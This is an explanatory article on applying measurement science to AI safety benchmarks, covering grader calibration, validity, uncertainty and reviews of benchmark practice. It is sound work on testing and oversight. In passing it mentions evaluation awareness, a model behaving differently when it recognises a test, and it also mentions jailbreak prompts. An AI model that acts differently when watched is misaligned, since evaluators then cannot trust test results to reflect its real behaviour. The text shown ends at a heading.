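# Metrology for AI safety testing: checking benchmarks against human judgement and ground truth

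## What it means to test a test

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. In AI safety, it includes finding out how far a safety test can be trusted before anyone acts on its result. Most such tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items (questions, prompts or scenarios) and a rule for scoring an AI model's responses. Developers and governments use safety benchmarks to compare models and to help decide whether one is fit for release. A benchmark is a measuring instrument, and it can fail as other instruments do. It can give inconsistent readings of the same object, read too high every time, or measure something other than what its makers intended.

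Laboratories check measuring instruments against objects whose value they already know. A maker of kitchen scales, for example, puts a certified one-kilogram weight on the pan. Nobody can check a safety test for language models in quite the same way, because no model has a certified degree of safety. Researchers use substitutes instead: repeated runs, human ratings, items with known answers, other benchmarks, and records of harm in real use.

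### From a policy goal to a score

Suppose a health ministry doesn't want a chatbot's replies to harm people who talk to it about hurting themselves, and a laboratory builds a benchmark to check this. The ministry's goal is about what happens to people, but the benchmark's result, say "96% safe", only describes text. Several steps connect the goal to the result, and each can introduce a different error.

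The laboratory first has to turn the goal into a construct, an abstract property that it can observe only through indicators. Here the construct is something like "handles self-harm conversations safely". If a chatbot declines to talk and gives the number of a crisis line, one could judge that it has handled the conversation safely or that it has abandoned someone who needed an answer. If the laboratory and the ministry disagree on this, the benchmark measures the wrong property, even if the rest of the work is good.

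The items come next, perhaps 500 opening messages. Explicit messages are easy to write, but real users may hint at the subject or reach it after an hour of talk about something else. Psychologists use the term construct under-representation when a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance when scores depend on something else, such as whether a message contains an obvious keyword.

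The model then produces its responses, usually choosing words partly by chance, so the same message can get a good reply on one run and a poor one on the next. The reply also depends on the model version, the sampling settings and any instructions the operator places before the conversation. A model may distinguish tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently in each.

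An automated grader, often a language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. It may pass a reply that puts a crisis number underneath dangerous advice, or flag a careful reply because it mentions medication. The laboratory then adds up the labels. A score of 96% on 500 items means that 20 replies were labelled unsafe, and the score is the same whether those replies were clumsily phrased or gave harmful instructions. If every item calls for caution, a chatbot that refuses everything gets full marks. The benchmark therefore also needs harmless messages, such as a pupil's question about a poet's suicide, for which refusal counts as a fault (over-refusal).

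### Measurand, accuracy and uncertainty

The standard definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) shares with seven other international bodies. A draft of a new edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, went to ballot in April 2026.

The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. A steel rod has a different length at 23 °C than at 20 °C, so "the length of the rod" does not specify a measurand unless the temperature is given. "Safety" is also too vague to be a measurand. A better candidate would be the share of replies that a panel of crisis counsellors would judge unsafe when a given version of a model, with no operator instructions, answers first messages in English from a stated population of adults. Any detail missing from the definition adds to what OIML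 calls definitional uncertainty, which is the smallest uncertainty that any measurement of that measurand can have. For example, if a model answers 8% of messages with a bare refusal and another 4% with bad advice, its unsafe rate is 4% if only bad advice counts as unsafe and 12% if bare refusals count too, and adding more test items would not narrow that gap.

Measuring can also disturb the object being measured. A voltmeter draws current from a battery and so lowers the voltage it reads. Evaluation awareness is a similar problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. An electrician can calculate the correction from the resistances of the battery and the voltmeter, but evaluators have no such formula for test results.

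Accuracy is the closeness of a measured value to a true value of the measurand. Precision is the closeness of repeated measurements to one another. A bathroom scale that always adds three kilograms is precise but inaccurate. So is a grader that always passes replies containing a crisis hotline number, because ten runs will yield similar, inflated scores. Repetition averages out random error, which varies unpredictably from run to run, but does not reduce systematic error. Precision also depends on which conditions are held constant. Repeatability is precision under the same procedure, operators, equipment and place over a short time, while reproducibility is precision across different places, operators and equipment. Metrologists express precision as a number, usually a standard deviation, but they don't assign a number to accuracy because they regard the true value as unknowable.

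They instead report uncertainty, the spread of values that one can attribute to the measurand given the available information. Uncertainty includes both systematic and random effects, and an uncertainty budget lists all its components. An error bar calculated only from the number of items therefore covers just one of them. For the self-harm benchmark, the budget would also need to include the grader's mistakes and the choice of items.

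### Calibration, with a worked example

Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to a trusted reference. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word in a different sense, for how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.) OIML defines calibration in two steps. In the first, the user applies the instrument to standards and records how its readings relate to the standards' values, including the uncertainties in both. In the second, the user applies that relation to convert a new reading into a measurement result. People often think of the first step alone as calibration.

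The grader in the example shows why the second step matters. Suppose clinicians label 1,000 responses from one chatbot, and the laboratory treats their labels as ground truth, meaning correct for the purpose of scoring. The clinicians are then the reference standard, and the invented figures below compare the grader with them.

| | Clinicians: unsafe | Clinicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
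| Grader: unsafe | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Grader: safe | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that it passes, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The unsafe rate is 12.5% based on the grader's labels and 10% based on the clinicians' labels.

Write *p* for the true unsafe rate and *q* for the share that the grader flags. Flags come from unsafe responses caught and safe responses wrongly flagged, so

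*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the grader flags 5.75% of a second chatbot's responses, the raw readings make this chatbot look about twice as safe as the first. The formula gives a true rate of 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1%, which makes it ten times as safe. Only about one in seven of these flags is correct. The correction assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both chatbots, which may not hold if they write in different styles. Any mistakes the clinicians made also carry over into the corrected rates.

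A result is traceable if it can be related to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations. A shop scale is traced to test weights, the test weights to a national standard, and the national standard to the definition of the kilogram. Each link adds uncertainty. For the chatbot, the chain runs from the grader to the clinicians and usually stops there, because few laboratories have checked clinicians' labels against actual outcomes. OIML cautions that even a complete chain does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that there are no mistakes.

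### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational testers, who have measured abstract properties for over a century, have their own pair of terms. The first, reliability, is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result, and is close to precision. When people do the measuring, reliability is usually judged by how often they agree, corrected for chance. Two raters who each call 90% of replies safe would agree on 82% of them even if they labelled at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above that chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it, so raters who agree on 91% of replies score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to larger groups and graded scales.

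Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in his 1989 chapter *Validity* that people validate the inferences and actions they base on scores, not the test itself. A score of 96% on the self-harm benchmark may well support the claim "this model rarely gives dangerous replies to explicit first messages in English". The same score, from the same items and grader, gives little support to the claim "this product is safe for teenagers in crisis".

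Michael Kane, who worked in the same tradition, turned this into a procedure. Anyone who wants to use a score lists the inferences behind the decision it will support, then looks for evidence on each, starting with the most doubtful. The inferences run from the observed responses to a score, from the score to how the model would respond to similar items, from there to its behaviour outside the test, and finally to a decision such as release. High reliability helps only with the early inferences.

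### The first thermometers

Calibration needs a reference, and that reference must itself be established somehow. Physicists faced this problem with temperature, as Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Granados Mateo explains Chang's argument in *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

Early experimenters needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, but they had no thermometer to confirm that any event did. Boiling water was the obvious candidate. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject in 1776, the boiling points marked on the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained part of the difference, and air dissolved in the water also mattered. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, once spent four weeks shaking a flask of water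 to drive the air out, and the water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually got a more dependable fixed point from the steam above boiling water, at standard pressure and in suitable vessels.

Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes reproduce a table from Chang in which mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree at 0 and at 100, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. One would need to know the temperature already to find out which liquid expands evenly with it.

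Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, calls this the problem of coordination. Testing a theory of a quantity requires a reliable way to measure it, but judging whether the measurements are reliable requires a theory of the quantity. One response was to define each quantity by the operation that measures it, so that temperature measured with mercury and temperature measured with alcohol are two different quantities. The AI equivalent would be to say that safety is whatever the benchmark measures. One objection Tal lists is that such a definition makes every instrument automatically reliable. Another response, which the physicist Ernst Mach favoured, was to choose a standard fluid by convention and deny that any further fact made the choice right or wrong.

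Henri Victor Regnault, a nineteenth-century French experimentalist, found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He built several thermometers of one type, varied a detail that should not matter, and checked whether they still agreed. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 °C at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another. Since one object cannot have two temperatures at once, the disagreement counted heavily against mercury thermometers, though the results did not prove air thermometers right.

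Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an inherited standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People's sense of hot and cold was good enough to show that early thermometers roughly tracked temperature, and later thermometers showed where that sense was wrong. Scientists have no certain foundation for their standards, so they justify them by the increasing coherence among instruments and theory. For example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. Each was open to doubt, but their readings converged around −40 °C.

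Agreement between methods can also make them look more accurate than they are. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much clay pieces shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. Chang, quoted in NYU's notes, says the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their chief merit was agreeing with each other. Safety benchmarks that share a grader or borrow one another's items will agree too. Agreement is most informative when the instruments share few sources of error.

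### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Much of this carries over to AI safety testing. A laboratory can state its measurand, repeat its runs, calibrate its grader and publish an uncertainty budget. It can follow Regnault's method by rephrasing the self-harm messages without changing their meaning and checking whether the score changes. It can also start with the clinicians' judgement, study the replies on which the clinicians and the grader disagree, revise the grader or the clinicians' guidelines, and repeat the process.

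Under OIML's definitions, measurement does not apply to nominal properties, which have no magnitude, and the bare label "unsafe" is one of these. Counting does qualify as measurement, so the share of unsafe replies is a measurable quantity. A severity score from one to five is an ordinal quantity, like a patient's rating of pain from zero to five. Differences and ratios between such values have no physical meaning, so an average severity of 1.2 does not mean that a model is half as dangerous as one with an average of 2.4.

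Measurement does not require a natural unit. Engineers define Rockwell hardness by the procedure for testing it, and clinical chemists express the concentration of the hormone lutropin by comparison with a reference preparation from the World Health Organization. AI safety testing also lacks reference materials. A laboratory could freeze a model whose weights are public and circulate it to show whether two laboratories get the same score, but somebody would still have to decide what the right score was.

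That decision is the deepest difference, because people disagree about what safety consists of, partly on ethical grounds. Tal doubts that the kind of iteration that fixed temperature can settle what a questionnaire on well-being or quality of life ought to measure, since ethical considerations affect validity there and vary with context. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) argues that the meaning of "quality of life", unlike that of "temperature", cannot be standardised. Safe handling of a self-harm conversation resembles temperature in some respects and quality of life in others. Careful raters can converge on whether a reply contains instructions for a method of self-harm. But informed people will go on differing about how far a chatbot should respect an adult's wish not to be sent to a crisis line, and a benchmark that reports a single number builds in one answer to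 that question.

Models also differ from mercury, which expands just as it did before anyone published a temperature scale. Developers can train a model on a published benchmark, or on something much like it, and its score may then rise without a matching change in the behaviour the score was meant to represent.

### How metrology reached AI

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) proposed treating the benchmarks used to rank AI systems as measuring instruments and reporting their precision and resolution (the smallest difference an instrument can detect). Its test case was WS353, a dataset of 353 word pairs that over 1,500 publications had cited. For each pair, 13 to 16 people had rated the words' similarity from 0 to 10. A system scored well if it ranked the pairs much as the average rater did.

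The raters were a noisy reference. For a typical word pair, their scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59. To estimate resolution, Welty and colleagues asked new raters which of two word pairs was more similar. They concluded that WS353 could not safely separate pairs less than 1.8 points apart. Such pairs make up nearly half of all possible comparisons.

Welty and colleagues then re-examined four published systems, whose rank correlations with the average rater were 0.739, 0.784, 0.810 and 0.841. When they compared each system with individual raters, its correlation varied by about 0.4 from the rater who agreed with it least to the one who agreed most, and none of the six pairwise differences between systems was statistically significant. They concluded that WS353 could not distinguish the four systems. That conclusion may be somewhat too strong,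 because the significance test appears to treat the four sets of correlations as independent samples. All four sets use the same raters, so a paired test would detect smaller differences. The systems also kept the same order both times Welty and colleagues had new raters score the word pairs.

The scores changed from one version of the reference to the next. The best system's score fell from 0.841 to 0.748 and then to 0.670, below the worst system's original score. Part of the reference was out of date, and the average similarity of "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19. Anyone comparing a score from one version with a score from another would have drawn a false conclusion about the systems.

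Welty and colleagues also noticed that metrology has no concept of validity, the question of whether scores represent what they should. This question arises for word similarity because it has no true value to compare scores with. They took the concept from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with mental tests.

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) called for a discipline of "model metrology". Researchers in machine translation and elsewhere had already spent years on rigorous metrics, but other fields had picked up their lessons only haphazardly. The new discipline would collect such work into one body of knowledge about measurement.

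The idea entered the safety agenda in 2025. That April, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical research. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), has a separate heading for "metrology for AI risk assessment". Song, Xue and colleagues judge that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They also judge that benchmarks and audits often have weak internal validity (scores reflect the quirks of the test), external validity (results do not carry over to real use) and construct validity (scores do not capture the intended concept, such as deception or power-seeking). This is the opinion of a large group of specialists, supported by a few references but not by a count of benchmarks. They argue that better measurement would allow smaller safety margins. If a score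 may be off by five points, a cautious regulator has to set the limit five points stricter, and a more precise test would let the regulator relax it somewhat.

The same document's glossary defines validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. Messick would have objected to this definition because a laboratory could establish the self-harm benchmark's validity once, and the ministry could then rely on it for teenagers, hour-long conversations and languages in which nobody had tried it.

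## What reviews of published benchmarks have found

Two research groups have reviewed large sets of benchmark papers to see how often the papers include evidence that a benchmark measures the right thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, on subjects from arithmetic to harmlessness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks concerned with safety in a broad sense.

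### How the reviewers chose and coded the papers

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not introduce a new benchmark. In a trial on 50 papers, it kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept, plus two that a person would have rejected. Twenty-nine specialists read the 522 papers that passed this screening and kept 445.

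The specialists then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper: what the authors wanted to measure, where the items came from, how the authors scored responses and what they claimed. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks dealt with alignment, the category that includes harmlessness, so the results mostly describe tests of ability.

Yu and colleagues searched conference proceedings and preprints for words such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "red teaming", and included any benchmark intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. They worked in batches until they stopped finding new kinds of practice, after about 160 benchmarks, then coded 50 more to make sure. This stopping rule is better for finding kinds of flaw than for estimating how common each one is, because a batch with no new kind of flaw can still change the proportion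 of benchmarks that have a known one. Yu and colleagues say readers should treat their counts as indicative trends, not precise measurements.

### What safety benchmarks cover

The main counts from Yu and colleagues are as follows.

| Practice | Benchmarks (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed dataset | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass/fail proportion | 166 | 79% |
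| Tests isolated single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| Grounds definitions or proxies in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled justification for those levels | 14 | 7% |

The figure of 81% comes from sorting benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. The largest group, with 170 benchmarks, tests for documented problems using prepared prompts, such as a known set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Another 33 look for new forms of risks people already anticipate; GPTFuzz, for example, generates new attack prompts automatically. Five test for problems that researchers know well from other parts of machine learning, such as the drop in performance on data unlike the training data. Only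 two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen, for example by letting several models interact.

Part of this imbalance is inherent to benchmarks. A fixed set of items contains only what its developers thought to include, and keeping the items fixed lets two laboratories compare their results. The 81% is therefore a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of all risks, but it doesn't mean that each of the 170 benchmarks is flawed. Few benchmarks state which risks they leave out, which is harder to excuse because the developers of any fixed test could do that in a paragraph.

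The pass/fail proportions are also legitimate measurements, but they ignore severity, which few benchmarks grade. Of the 36 that do, 22 rely on the authors' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason for their scale. The single-exchange tests cannot detect a chatbot whose advice gets worse over a long conversation.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks, 198 acknowledge some source of uncertainty, and Yu and colleagues found that most do so in a disclaimer. A reader can't judge from a warning that results may vary whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. In Bean and colleagues' more general sample, only 16% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

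### Definitions and evidence of validity

According to Bean and colleagues, 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring. The reviewers considered 52% of those definitions widely accepted and the rest contested, so about 41% of all the papers gave a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested terms, but authors who use it can still say which meaning they chose.

These particular figures are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on 68% of answers on average. They agreed on 95% of papers about whether the benchmark was publicly available, but on only 54% about whether the paper defined what it was measuring. To correct for chance, Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but assumes that a rater answering at random picks every option equally often. Chance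 agreement on a yes-or-no question is then 50%, and the observed 54% gives a kappa of only 0.07. Even that may be too high, because two reviewers who each said "yes" to a random 78% of papers would agree on 66% of them. Agreement was 49% on the question about contested definitions, which had more than two possible answers. Bean and colleagues give no agreement figure for the count of statistical tests, though it is easier to tell whether a paper reports a confidence interval than whether it contains a proper definition.

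About half the papers, 53%, offered evidence that their benchmark measured its construct. The reviewers counted arguments as well as experiments, so an author could qualify by suggesting that a design better captured users' intentions. Bean and colleagues also report that 31% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but their detailed tallies show that this figure consists mostly of 119 benchmarks the reviewers already considered realistic. Only 23 papers compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, which is the evidence a health ministry would most want.

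About 43% of the benchmarks reviewed reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 39% included items chosen because they were readily accessible. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The reviewers judged that 435 papers made claims consistent with the scope of their own definitions and that only 18 did not. Their agreement on this question was 93%, among the highest in the review. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) nevertheless write in *Measuring what matters*, a web summary of the same review, that very few of the benchmarks offer rigorous evaluations. The paper itself makes the milder claim that almost every article had a weakness in at least one area, which can easily happen when articles are assessed on so many questions.

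### A checklist for benchmark authors

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. Authors should define what they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, explain any reuse of old datasets, guard against contamination (test items turning up in a model's training data), use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. Each part has several specific items. For example, authors who require a strict answer format should check whether the format itself causes failures, and those who use human raters should describe who the raters were.

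A benchmark score is less informative when the test items are unrepresentative. Some benchmarks take questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, a good score on a safety benchmark made only of explicit messages is little evidence of how well a model handles less explicit ones.

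Bean and colleagues applied the checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, as a demonstration. The GSM8K paper defined the task clearly, used newly written questions and reported results over several runs. It did not include a hidden set of questions or an analysis of the models' errors, and contamination has probably raised scores since. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning". A benchmark can therefore miss several items on the checklist and still support a modest claim.

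Bean and colleagues recommend that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item they skip. The checklist draws on earlier work on validity and on the reviewers' experience. They did not test whether benchmarks that satisfy more of its items produce scores that better predict behaviour elsewhere.

### How many authors check their graders against people?

Neither review includes a count of benchmarks that had checked the labels from a language model grader. Bean and colleagues found that 17% of the benchmarks in their sample used a language model to grade at least some items, but their coding questions did not cover such checks. Yu and colleagues observed that efforts to reduce uncertainty mostly concern graders and human annotators, but they gave no number.

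The closest count of how often automated graders are checked against human judgement comes from research on text generation, such as translation, summarisation and dialogue. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers and analysed 3,334 of them. The share of papers using a language model as a grader rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared such a grader with human evaluation, so about one in three papers that used an automated grader reported a check. When people reviewed 90 papers themselves, they agreed with the language model 89% of the time about whether a paper included this comparison. The proportion of safety benchmarks that report such a check could be higher or lower.

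Some recent safety benchmarks do report careful checks. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models comply with research integrity norms. Three people labelled 1,000 of its 21,600 responses, and each of its two automated graders matched the majority human label about 91% of the time. The graders agreed with each other on 96% of the responses that both had validly labelled, which suggests that they disagree with people on some of the same responses. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, people checked the questions instead. Undergraduates judged whether the questions were sound and realistic, and doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether each one represented its assigned risk. This kind of check improves the questions but does not show whether a grader scores the answers correctly.

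A grader's published agreement with human judgement may also not hold in another set-up. AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between its automated grader and human judgement. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a trained annotator scored 200 responses from two small models to AIR 2024 items. The annotator and the automated procedure agreed on 80% of them, for a kappa of 0.60. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, because the later check used one annotator and merged two of the benchmark's three scores. Still, anyone who had assumed the published 0.86 applied to this set-up would have trusted the grader too much.

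### From missing evidence to misleading scores

If a paper doesn't report a check, that does not show that the benchmark's scores are wrong. The authors may have run the check and left it out, or the benchmark may work well without it. Showing that a score is misleading requires investigating the benchmark itself.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. It was presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. The team started from one well-known critique and followed citations backwards and forwards. They sorted the problems they found into nine groups, which include poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and the gaming of tests. Because they selected publications for criticising benchmarks,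 the review can't show how common any problem is.

A model can score well for the wrong reason. Eriksson and colleagues describe one that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy. In most of the positive training images, however, the patient already had a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the model had learned to detect the drain. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed those images. In another case, GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. A reviewer who read only the benchmark papers could have missed both faults.

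Poor documentation can hide such faults, but a poorly documented benchmark may also rank models correctly. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices and found that most did not report statistical significance. Suppose one such benchmark has 500 independent items, on which two models score 95% and 70%. Readers can calculate from these figures that the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is about 2.3 points. The 25-point lead is therefore secure, and the missing significance test hardly matters. If the scores are 95% and 94%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so the one-point lead could easily be due to chance and the missing test matters a great deal.

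Rankings can stay the same even when the reference is faulty, as they did when Welty and colleagues had new raters score WS353. A grader that misses a fifth of unsafe replies from every model may not change their order, but it makes all of them look safer, so a regulator with a fixed pass mark would approve models that should fail. If the grader is more lenient towards one model's style of writing, the order can change as well. Comparing benchmarks with one another or with real use can distinguish between these situations, but counting missing documentation does not.

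A test can also be reported well and still measure poorly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state whether they validated an automated grader against people, against another grader or not at all. A developer can meet that requirement by admitting that nobody checked. A regulator then knows which evidence to ask for, but the grader is no more accurate.

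The reviews also give every paper equal weight, whereas developers and regulators rely on a small number of benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority became widely used. Bean and colleagues left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The reviews' percentages describe the habits of researchers who publish benchmarks, but the few tests that influence release decisions could be better or worse than average.

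## Repeating a test: how much a score varies by chance and by set-up

Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark papers report uncertainty. Yet precision is the easiest part of measurement quality to check, because it needs no outside reference. A laboratory can repeat a test, change one condition at a time and see how far the score moves. The conditions include the sample of items, randomness in the model's output, the wording of the prompts, the answer format, the test software and the version of the model.

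### The sample of items

Suppose a model gives safe replies to 180 of 200 test messages, or 90%. A different 200 messages of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. If the messages are independent, the standard error of a proportion *p* on *n* messages is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is 90% plus or minus about 4 points. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many messages.

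Items are often not independent. A benchmark may contain 40 original messages, called seeds, and five paraphrases of each. A model that mishandles one paraphrase will probably mishandle others from the same seed, so each extra paraphrase adds less information than a new message would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per seed and *ρ* is the correlation between items from the same seed. With five paraphrases and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 items then carry as much information as about 67 independent ones, and the interval widens to about plus or minus 7 points.

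The same correction applies when a laboratory runs each item several times and counts every run as a separate result. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites a 2024 analysis by Miller in which correct standard errors could be more than three times those usually reported. A threefold increase corresponds to a design effect of 9.

A perfect score needs a different calculation, because the formula above gives a standard error of zero. One can instead find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For 300 independent trials, solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same answer. A chatbot that passed all 300 could therefore still fail about 10,000 times in a million similar conversations. If the 300 trials were five paraphrases each of 60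 seeds, and paraphrases of a seed always passed or failed together, there would be only 60 independent trials and the limit would be about 5%.

### Chance in the model's output

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model departs from the most likely next word. Many evaluators set it to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely word. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that outputs still vary at this setting, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

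A model's answers can vary in wording between runs without changing its safety score. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to each of two models five times at temperature zero. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models, reworded 98% of its repeat answers, but the automated grader's safety label never changed for either model. With no changes in 370 requests, the 95% interval for the rate of label changes is 0 to 1.0%. People usually use models at higher temperatures, where labels are less stable. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 20% of successful jailbreaks failed when researchers repeated them.

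Scores on long tasks can vary more by chance. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of the same network tested two unnamed models as agents, meaning that the models used software tools over many steps. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 79 hacking puzzles in Intercode, at a temperature of 0.7. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the puzzles, and Model F did so for 57%. A single attempt would have been a poor guide to whether either model could solve these puzzles. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

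### Accuracy on these items and accuracy on similar ones

Extra runs stop helping because they reduce only one of two kinds of error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), sets out the distinction formally. It defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed items, and generalised accuracy as the model's performance on all potential items similar to those.

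Let *pᵢ* be the chance that a model answers item *i* correctly. Write *B* for the variance of *pᵢ* between items, and *W* for the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which measures inconsistency on the same item. With *n* independent items and *K* runs of each, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(*W*/(*nK*))

generalised accuracy: √((*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*).

Adding runs shrinks both terms that contain *W*, but only adding items shrinks the term that contains *B*. At a score of 90%, *B* and *W* add up to 0.09. If *B* is 0.06 and *W* is 0.03, the 95% intervals for 200 items are as follows.

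| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.4 points | ±4.2 points |
| 5 | ±1.1 points | ±3.6 points |
| 10 | ±0.8 points | ±3.5 points |

More runs would not bring the right-hand figure below 3.4. The usual single-run formula gives 4.2, which is correct for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own items without good evidence that they differ on similar items. NIST's *New Report*, an official summary of the publication, says this happened with some pairs of models.

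Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). They compared simple averages with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

log(*pᵢⱼ*/(1 − *pᵢⱼ*)) = *aⱼ* − *dᵢ*,

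where *pᵢⱼ* is the chance that AI model *j* answers item *i* correctly, *aⱼ* is the AI model's capability and *dᵢ* is the item's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of items, which is what allows conclusions about items outside the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. It depends on more assumptions, though the analyst can check some of them against the data.

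The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one using small tables of data and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on each table question, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. A laboratory with a fixed budget would therefore do better to add new questions to the table task, while extra runs would be relatively more useful on the logic task. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' ratings, so either the models find different questions hard or the ratings are unreliable.

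All three benchmarks measure ability, but the distinction applies equally to safety tests. "Similar items" means items like the ones in the benchmark, so whatever statistical model is used, the interval does not cover kinds of message that the benchmark leaves out.

### Wording

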